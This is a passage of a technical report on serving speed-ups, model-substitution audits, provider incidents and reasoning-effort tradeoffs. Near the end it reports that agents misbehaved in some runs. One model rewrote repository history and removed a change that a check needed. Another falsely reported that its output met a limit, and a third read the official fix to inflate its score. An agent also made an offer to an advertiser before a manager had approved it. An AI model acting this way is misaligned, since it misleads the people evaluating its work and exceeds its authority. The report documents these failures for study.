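Kim attributes the difference to the text that engineers use to tune the rounding. Many methods use short pieces of web text, while NariQ uses the tokens that the 16-bit model wrote during agent sessions. The result is promising, but Kim works at the company that released NariQ, tested one model and gave the agent one attempt per task. With so few tasks, a loss of about four points could have gone undetected. Unsloth's figures also come from a different agent program, so the two halves of the table are only roughly comparable.

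The evidence on coding agents at around 4 bits is mostly reassuring. Kim cites a 4-bit version from Nvidia that solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the 16-bit model. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four open models competition programming problems and a tool for running their code. They found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits, but their test was not very sensitive. With AWQ, the largest model's correct solutions fell from 48 to 37 out of 345 attempts, which narrowly missed significance when they treated each problem as one unit. The models also worked differently at 4 bits. With 16-bit weights, the smallest model solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it. With AWQ, it solved none without running its code and 25 after running it. Its score was almost the same, but it needed more calls, and each call adds waiting time.

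*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a less favourable study by Dong and colleagues, in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic application tasks. Careful 8-bit quantization therefore looks safe, but a 4-bit model needs testing on the actual job, at its actual length.

### Compressing the KV cache

In Erdil's long-prompt example, shrinking the KV cache to a quarter of its size would cut the cost of cache reads from about $6 to $1.50 per million output tokens. A server can shrink the cache by storing its numbers with fewer bits or by deleting the entries for some earlier tokens (eviction).

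Storing the cache at 8 bits seems to do little harm. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, a model with its weights, intermediate results and cache all at 8 bits stayed close to the 16-bit version. With all three at 4 bits, its reasoning grew longer and its accuracy fell. *ThinKV* (2025) reported the same from compressing only the cache of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, on coding problems. The longer answers took up part of the memory that the compression had freed.

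Eviction can compress the cache further, but it fails differently because the model can no longer look up the deleted text. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) found that methods which keep the tokens the model attends to most work well on reasoning tasks and sometimes beat the full cache. With very small caches, though, the models sometimes produced longer reasoning. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that deleting a small number of cache entries with unusually large values sent models into repetitive loops. A method that protects these entries and deletes others partly at random beat the best earlier eviction method by more than 4% in accuracy, with a cache a quarter of the original size.

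Speed-ups can also cause damage that final-answer accuracy doesn't show. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) gave models a fixed piece of reasoning, compressed the cache and checked whether the answers still followed from the reasoning. With ten eviction methods, final answers could remain about as accurate while their connection to the reasoning weakened considerably. Storing the cache at lower precision had much less effect, probably because every step remained in the cache. This matters most in clinical calculation, one of the tasks tested, and in other work where someone must check the reasoning as well as the answer.

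### The Pareto Atlas

The results of these studies are hard to combine because each uses its own model, chip and test. *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on common scales of cost, quality and waiting time. It uses 54 measurements of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three Nvidia chips, and fills in the rest with a simulator fitted to those measurements. For 18 of the 36 configurations, no other configuration was at least as good on every scale and better on one. Nine of these 18 combined several methods.

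Quality was measured on 200 school mathematics problems. Strict marking requires the answer in the prescribed form, and flexible marking accepts the right number in any form.

| Version | Strict marking | Flexible marking | Time per token, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.5% | 80.0% | 1 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.0% | 80.5% | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 72.0% | 81.0% | 0.34 to 0.53 |
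| 8-bit KV cache | 0% | 0% | not stated |

The 4-bit model calculated as well as the original but followed the answer format less reliably. The difference would affect a program that reads the answers, though a person might not notice it.

The configurations with an 8-bit KV cache answered none of the 200 questions correctly but ran at normal throughput, so a benchmark that measured only speed would have missed the failure. Some of them are among the 18 undominated configurations because nothing else was faster, so Tumkur and colleagues had to set a minimum quality before recommending any. The test used the serving program's simplest 8-bit setting, without first calibrating the scale of the numbers. The careful 8-bit version described above stayed close to the original, so these results don't show that 8-bit caches fail in general.

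The atlas is a small study that cost $18 to run. It tested one 7-billion-weight model with 512-token prompts and 128-token answers, so it provides little evidence about agents with long conversations. Sampling error on the quality test is about three points either way. The cheapest recommended configuration, at $0.106 per million tokens, relies on skipping part of the attention calculation, which Tumkur and colleagues only simulated. The finding that 8-bit weights give a large speedup with almost no loss in quality is the most useful, because they measured it directly on all three chips.

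### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even a provider that keeps the 16-bit weights can return different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

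Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because GPU programs add numbers in different groupings depending on how many requests they process together. A customer's request shares its batch with whatever other requests are running, so the batch size changes with the load. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, which is evidence against many engineers' earlier explanation that the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel units finish.

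The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers differ from that word on, since each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

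Yuan and colleagues tested 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these set-ups, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. That test has only 30 problems, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about one point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

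Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making every GPU program add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. In a separate speed test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the fix raised the time from 26 seconds to 55, which the lab cut to 42 by improving one of the programs. The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang have since added similar modes, but *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that these modes still gave different results for the model Gemma 3 4B when the batch, the prompt chunks or the use of the prompt cache changed. *LLM-42* (2026) also points out that a single request for reproducible output slows every request in its batch. Throughput fell by 56% in its test.

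*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the slowdown by keeping the faster GPU programs and fixing only the few settings that depended on the batch. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes.

Xin and colleagues also tested whether load makes answers worse. They ran 1,319 mathematics problems through an ordinary server at three levels of load. For Qwen3-30B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A customer who moves a job from the fast tier to the batch tier should therefore expect some answers to change because of load alone, and would need to test many questions to tell this variation from a real loss of quality.

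### A smaller model sold for speed

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes it as a smaller model than GPT-5.3-Codex, not the same model on faster hardware, so its weights and output distribution are different. At launch it accepted only text, up to 128,000 tokens, and was meant for quick, targeted edits that a developer watches and corrects, while OpenAI's larger models worked alone for hours or days.

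OpenAI's ultrafast tier and Spark both run on Cerebras chips. Switching from the standard tier to ultrafast keeps the same model, but switching from GPT-5.3-Codex to Spark brings both a faster chip and a weaker model. Comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with Spark therefore can't separate the effect of the chip from that of the model.

Techzine also reports changes that speed up all of OpenAI's models without changing their weights. OpenAI cut the overhead of each exchange between the customer's program and its servers by 80% and halved the time to first token. On the median Codex call recorded by Zhu and colleagues, halving the wait for the first token would save about 1.5 seconds. Decoding at 1,000 tokens per second would save 2.8 seconds, so on such a call a customer could get more than half of the time Spark would save while keeping the larger model.

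## Audits and incident reports on the quality of live services

Laboratory tests can show which speed-ups change a model's output, but customers can't see which speed-ups a live service uses. Anthropic and OpenAI say their fast tiers run the same model as their standard tiers, but outsiders can't inspect the weights on the companies' machines, so they have to look for evidence in the answers. Auditors have compared answers from companies that host open models and from resellers that pass requests on to OpenAI or Anthropic, but they have done very little to compare the tiers that the model makers sell directly.

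### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

An *endpoint* is an address at which a company offers one model. Because a model's answers vary from one request to the next, an auditor has to compare many answers from the endpoint with many from a copy that the auditor trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both copies several times, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and calculates

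distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, an answer matches answers in the other group about as often as those in its own, and the distance is close to zero. To find out how much distance arises by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. The test flags the endpoint if the real distance is larger than, say, 99% of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to about one honest endpoint in a hundred.

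Gao and colleagues' test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each. They had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern) most of these models themselves. In the summer of 2024 they ran the test on 31 endpoints where nine companies sold Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. At the 1% significance level, chance alone would flag fewer than one of the 31 on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

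A flag shows that the answers differ, but not that they are worse. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

Auditors can run the published weights of an open model themselves. For Claude or GPT models, they have to use the maker's own endpoint as the reference. They can then show that a reseller's answers differ from Anthropic's, but not whether Anthropic serves the model it describes.

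### Missed substitutions and false alarms

Mild quantisation is hard to detect from text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right 49–52% of the time, about the same as guessing, although similar classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Gao and colleagues' test caught fewer than a fifth of 8-bit substitutions in smaller models.

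Asking a model for its name doesn't help either, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one. A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens allow a stronger test, but in March 2025 neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock returned them.

Tests can also raise false alarms, because honest hosts add their own instructions to a prompt or change the temperature, and both alter the answers. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran several published tests on five models under six such set-ups. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, which is meant to detect hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model. LLMmap and ZeroPrint are other tests that need only the text of the answers.

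| Test | False alarms, ordinary set-up | False alarms, six set-ups | Substitutions caught, six set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 1 of 16 | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |

Gao and colleagues' test caught every substitution, but under these conditions it also flagged nearly every honest host. Older audits may therefore have flagged hosts that had changed only a setting.

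Fang and colleagues' test, KBF, uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It keeps only the questions that the model answers the same way every time, including those it always gets wrong. Other models gave the same answers only 44% to 79% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 the test uses 681 questions, on which the model's answers differed from its recorded ones 4.3% of the time. The auditor flags a host whose answers differ significantly more often than that. The comparison of tests was made by the designers of one of them, and such comparisons usually favour the designers' own test. A test built to ignore changes in set-up may also miss a mild loss of precision.

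*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper test, which asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which items they pick most often. Once the auditor has stored a reference record, an audit takes five questions with 50 answers each and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. More than 99.5% of its verdicts were right for the four models in the cost analysis. Its target false-alarm rate is one in 20 honest endpoints, and here too a changed setting can cause a flag. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that text-based tests wrongly flag honest hosts because of the hosts' own instructions, and it instead examines which tools a model chooses.

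### What resellers deliver

Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and flagged seven, six of them sold as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold for flagging, while others were far beyond it. On one platform, the model sold as Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference on 47.9% of the questions, about eleven times as often as Opus disagrees with itself.

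Seven platforms sold Claude models in a cheap tier and a more expensive one. The test flagged Opus 4.6 in the cheap tier on five platforms and in the expensive tier on one. It flagged Sonnet 4.6 in the cheap tier on two platforms and in the expensive tier on one. Cheaper tiers of the same advertised model often gave different answers on these platforms.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) found a similar pattern across 20 services. It flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive. Price is also an unreliable guide for any single service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

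Partial substitution is harder to detect. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, two rounds of questions detected 95% of cases only when the reseller sent at least 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or at least 22% to 55% to another model of the same class.

These results provide little evidence about half-price tiers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A reseller's price far below the official one is suspicious because the reseller has to pay for every official token it passes on, but the model makers can sell their own spare capacity at a discount.

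### Model makers' checks on other hosts

Companies that publish open models have a reason to audit the services that host them, since a badly run copy harms the model's reputation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the results with its own service. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* uses two measures. *Trigger similarity* is the extent to which the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. *Schema accuracy* is the share of the host's tool calls that are in the correct format, which matters because a program can't run a malformed call. The table gives some of the November 2025 results for Kimi K2 0905.

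| Host or program | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI Turbo | at least 80% | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang | at least 80% | 73.1% |
| Baseten | at least 80% | 72.5% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service averaged 84% similarity, so the company accepts scores above 80%. Groq's tool calls were all well formed, but its model called tools on different requests from Moonshot's. Nebius's model made about half as many calls as Moonshot's. For the later K2 Thinking model, schema accuracy ranged from 83% to 100%.

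Most of the low schema scores probably come from the serving software. Four commercial hosts scored between 72% and 73%, almost the same as the open-source program SGLang. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer saw the same failure when running the published weights on vLLM's standard version. Moonshot advised hosts to update their software and force the output into the correct format. Moonshot's own service also had an advantage because it automatically corrected malformed labels in earlier messages, while other hosts passed them on to the model. Moonshot competes with these hosts, but it published half of its test requests and the program that scores them.

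Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot released with the K2.6 model, reports that many complaints arose because hosts or users had chosen the wrong temperature or similar settings. Moonshot enforced the correct settings on its own service but still found differences, which it called widespread. The newer checks include long mathematics problems, which expose KV cache faults and quantisation losses that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, far more work than checking which model is running, which an auditor can do for a few cents.

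Buyers can't judge a host's performance by its price either. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charge within 5% of the official price for popular open models, but their performance varies much more. Some hosts also limit prompts to less than the length the model supports.

### Incidents that providers reported

Providers can inspect their own systems, so their incident reports identify causes that outside tests can't find. Anthropic has published two detailed reports: *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on the summer of 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on the spring of 2026.

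| Fault | Began | Repaired | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | not published |
| Likely tokens dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | not published |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | not published |
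| Earlier reasoning deleted from sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | not published |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | not published |

In August 2025, a routing error sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine change on 29 August made the error much more common. Later requests in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

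The other two faults that summer came from attempts to generate tokens faster. One optimisation on Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The other involved a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. It should make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most likely one. Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

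The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes. Batch sizes change with load, so load could have affected how often customers encountered the bug. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in the report indicates that it did so intentionally.

Users complained from early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until near the end of the month. The company's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public status log, lists the incident as closed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. An outside audit would probably have missed the early stage too, because only 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong server, and a sample of 250 would have included about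 two of them.

OpenAI had a shorter failure when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, an automatic router sent each question either to a quick model or to a slower one that reasons first. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He did not say what share of requests was affected.

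The 2026 case at Anthropic began when the company deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Claude Code displayed a notice, but most users kept the new default, and many complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days and called it the wrong trade-off.

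Two further changes made the complaints harder to interpret. The first was meant to shorten waits by having Claude Code delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn, so the model no longer had its reasons for earlier edits. The deletions also caused cache misses, which probably used up customers' limits faster. Anthropic then instructed the models to keep their text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and one test later showed a 3% drop in quality.

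Anthropic's public statements during the dispute were accurate but narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, rejected claims that the company had deliberately weakened the model. The weights had not changed, and Anthropic says its API was unaffected, but subscribers still got worse answers under the same model name. An audit of the API would have missed all three changes, because they were in the product built on top of it.

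Users' own measurements were also unreliable. One user concluded from session records that Claude's thinking had shrunk by about 67% by late February. Cherny replied on Hacker News that the records might no longer show the thinking. Readers also have to trust the provider's account, and Anthropic published the share of requests affected for only one of its six faults.

Outsiders can detect when a model behind an API changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens, because even a tiny change to the model then alters how often each one appears. It found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded three changes to one DeepSeek model at Fireworks between June and December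 2025, and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Neither method shows whether a change made the answers worse.

### Comparisons between tiers

Moonshot's test comes closest to a direct comparison of fast and standard answers. Turbo, which Moonshot sells as a faster version of the same model, passed both checks for K2 0905 and K2 Thinking. The test covered only tool calls, and Moonshot ran it itself.

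Other studies used several tiers without comparing the quality of their answers. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) sent 1,034 requests to each of three tiers of Google's cloud service. The standard tier returned two errors and the other two returned none. With 40 simultaneous users, the slowest 5% of standard requests took at least 14.1 seconds, while the typical priority request took about 4 seconds at every load. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) ran GPT-5 through both the batch and the standard tier on Azure. In one experiment it used batch for one way of combining images and standard for another, so a difference in scores could come from either the tier or the method. Fronset's matching scores for batch and immediate processing also don't establish whether the tiers give equally good answers.

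Studies of "batching" can also mislead because the word has two meanings. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested *prompt batching*, in which a user puts several texts in one prompt and asks for a label for each. This made local models 1.23 to 1.86 times as fast and changed their average accuracy score by between −0.023 and +0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding unusable answers. On a provider's batch tier, each text keeps its own prompt, so these accuracy losses don't apply.

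*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) also documents labels at Anthropic and AWS that show which tier served a request. Such labels give no information about precision or other settings. Providers sometimes switch the model as well. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers of Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one coding benchmark, every task went to Opus 4.8.

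An outsider could easily check whether a fast tier runs a different model. By Miao and colleagues' estimates, a reference record of GPT-6 Sol's standard tier would cost $0.69, and an audit of the fast tier, which is priced at twice the standard rate, would cost about $0.07. But their test uses one-word choices with little or no reasoning, so it would probably miss a fault that appears only in long answers. Finding a small loss of quality takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 78%, an auditor would need about 6,500 graded answers from each tier.

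## Experiments on spending more compute per answer

Changing a model's reasoning effort can change its accuracy by tens of percentage points, whereas the difference in quality between two service tiers may be too small for an auditor to detect. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested eight models on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, and on three other sets of tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, solved 25% of the AIME problems with reasoning off and 97% at extra-high effort. Such gains require more tokens and usually a longer wait.

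### One long chain or several attempts

A model can write one longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Reasoning tokens count as output tokens in the formula for total time, so the wait grows with the length of the chain, and so does the cost:

cost = prompt tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

The server can also make N attempts at the same question in parallel, after which a vote or a checker picks one answer:

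time = time to first token + tokens in the longest attempt ÷ output speed + checking time

cost = N × cost of one attempt + cost of checking

At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price of $40 per million output tokens and a speed of 50 tokens per second, a 2,000-token attempt costs 8 cents and takes 40 seconds, excluding the prompt. A 10,000-token chain costs 40 cents and takes 200 seconds. Five parallel 2,000-token attempts also cost 40 cents but take little more than 40 seconds.

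The benefit of extra attempts depends on how the customer chooses among them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model makes five independent attempts at a question, each with a 60% chance of being correct, there is a 99% chance that at least one is correct. A perfect checker, such as a complete test suite, will then find a correct attempt. A majority vote gives the right answer only 68% of the time if the wrong attempts all agree. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being correct, the checker still succeeds 92% of the time, but the vote succeeds only 32% of the time under the same assumption.

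A real model's attempts at the same task are not independent. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks, each a simulated workday in an organisation where other models play the colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort passed 68.2% of single runs. If its runs were independent, it would pass 97% of tasks at least once in three tries and 32% all three times. The actual figures were 84.0% and 50.0%, because the model passes some tasks almost every time and fails others almost every time. The results of one run each from the two or three best models did not differ significantly from those of the same number of runs by the best model.

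Reaching the 84% also requires a checker that can recognise the successful run. Barres and colleagues asked five of the tested models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without showing them the grading criteria. Four of the five rejected only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In two runs of one task, GPT-6.2 Astra offered an advertiser a new broadcast slot before the sales manager had agreed to it, and the judging models approved both runs every time they read them. An agent that sends emails as it works also can't take them back if another attempt turns out better. Parallel attempts therefore suit work that somebody can inspect before it takes effect, such as a code change.

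### The first reasoning models

Researchers were using extra computation to improve accuracy before providers offered effort settings. According to a summary by Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Exstill*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a small model could outperform one 14 times its size if it used extra computation well. This held on problems that the small model could already partly solve, as more attempts can't help if every attempt fails.

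Models trained to reason at length before answering came next, including OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, o1 in December and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary models on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o solved 14.6% of the problems, o1-mini 53.3%, DeepSeek-R1 60.8%, o1 72.5% and the slightly later o3-mini 77.1%. On two-digit addition, GPT-4o mini was right 99.9% of the time and o1 100%, but o1's answers cost about 350 times as much.

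### Accuracy at each effort level

Sun, Kwon and colleagues changed only the effort setting and kept the tasks and prompts the same. The table shows the share of tasks that the cheapest and the most expensive GPT-5.6 models solved. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro consists of programming tasks from real code repositories, and the study used 44 of them.

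| Test | Model | Off | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2026 | Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
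| Terminal-Bench | Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | Luna | 40.9% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 56.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | Sol | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

On the question sets, going from no reasoning to low effort brings the largest gain. Higher settings help Sol less than Luna. On the AIME, going from low to extra-high effort adds 3 points for Sol and 21 for Luna. The agent results are much less precise because each of the 44 tasks ran only once per setting, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

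Other tests show the same diminishing returns. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on choosing the right meaning of a word in a sentence. Raising the effort to the top setting improved the weak GPT-5 Nano from 77.0% to 84.3%, but improved the much stronger GPT-5.5 only from 95.0% to 95.6%. Grok 4.3 fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.9%.

Barres and colleagues ran nine models on the simulated workdays at two effort levels. All nine passed more tasks at the higher level, but the gain was statistically significant only for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5.5 passed 20.2% of tasks at low effort and 47.0% at maximum, where it wrote 57 times as many reasoning tokens and its median run took 13.8 minutes instead of 3.7. Across the nine models, extra reasoning led to 30% fewer failures to take a required action, but only 10% fewer cases of doing something forbidden,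 such as making a promise the agent shouldn't.

The number of reasoning tokens is a poor guide to quality across different models. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort used an average of six reasoning tokens per run and passed 55.1% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort used 41,299 and passed 55.3%.

High effort is most wasteful on easy tasks, because models don't stop early when they have nothing left to work out. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that the top setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, its average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort. Sol averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. Each call resends the whole conversation, so input charges made up $0.43 of the $0.97 increase.

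Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money. On agent tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the tasks cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort.

A test that a model already passes at its lowest effort level can't show whether more effort improves accuracy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two software-building tasks at all five effort levels, though on one task the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

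### When more thinking lowers accuracy

On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved five new tasks when moved from high to extra-high effort but failed eight it had solved before. Kimi K3's score fell from 80.9% at high effort to 73.0% at maximum. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 42.7% of the tasks with reasoning off and between 29.2% and 37.1% at its four effort levels.

Much of this could be luck, since each task ran only once per setting. When Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran another set of coding tasks four times, models lost tasks at higher effort about as often as chance would predict. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that accuracy was the same or lower at higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons across agent benchmarks. The models were from 2025 and included o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1.

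Some of the losses have visible causes. At maximum effort, the open model GLM-5.2 rewrote a code repository's history and deleted a change that the task's check required, while its lower-effort run passed. In a DNA task, Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the external check found that it did not. Sol's low-effort run passed. Models check their own work more at high effort, but this doesn't help if they check the wrong thing.

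Some apparent gains from higher effort are also misleading. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the repository's history can contain the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun, Kwon and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings.

### The cost of a correct answer

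Erol and colleagues combine accuracy and cost in one number, the *cost-of-pass*. It is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the expected cost of a correct answer, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average. On the 2024 AIME, an attempt by GPT-4o cost about 1 cent and succeeded 14.6% of the time, while an attempt by o3-mini cost about 2 cents and succeeded 77.1% of the time. A correct answer therefore cost about 7 cents with GPT-4o and 2.6 cents, less than half as much, with o3-mini.

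By this measure, a more expensive setting is better when it raises the success rate by a larger factor than the cost. Luna's success rate on the AIME triples from no reasoning to low effort, so low effort is better if an attempt costs less than three times as much. The rate rises only from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at extra-high effort, so extra-high effort is better only if an attempt costs less than 28% more. A setting that succeeds more than half of the time is always better than one that costs twice as much, because its success rate cannot double.

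Higher effort can reduce an agent's cost-of-pass, because an agent that thinks too little wastes calls. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Under the benchmark's harder condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of its episodes at low effort and 90% at high, using almost the same number of tokens.

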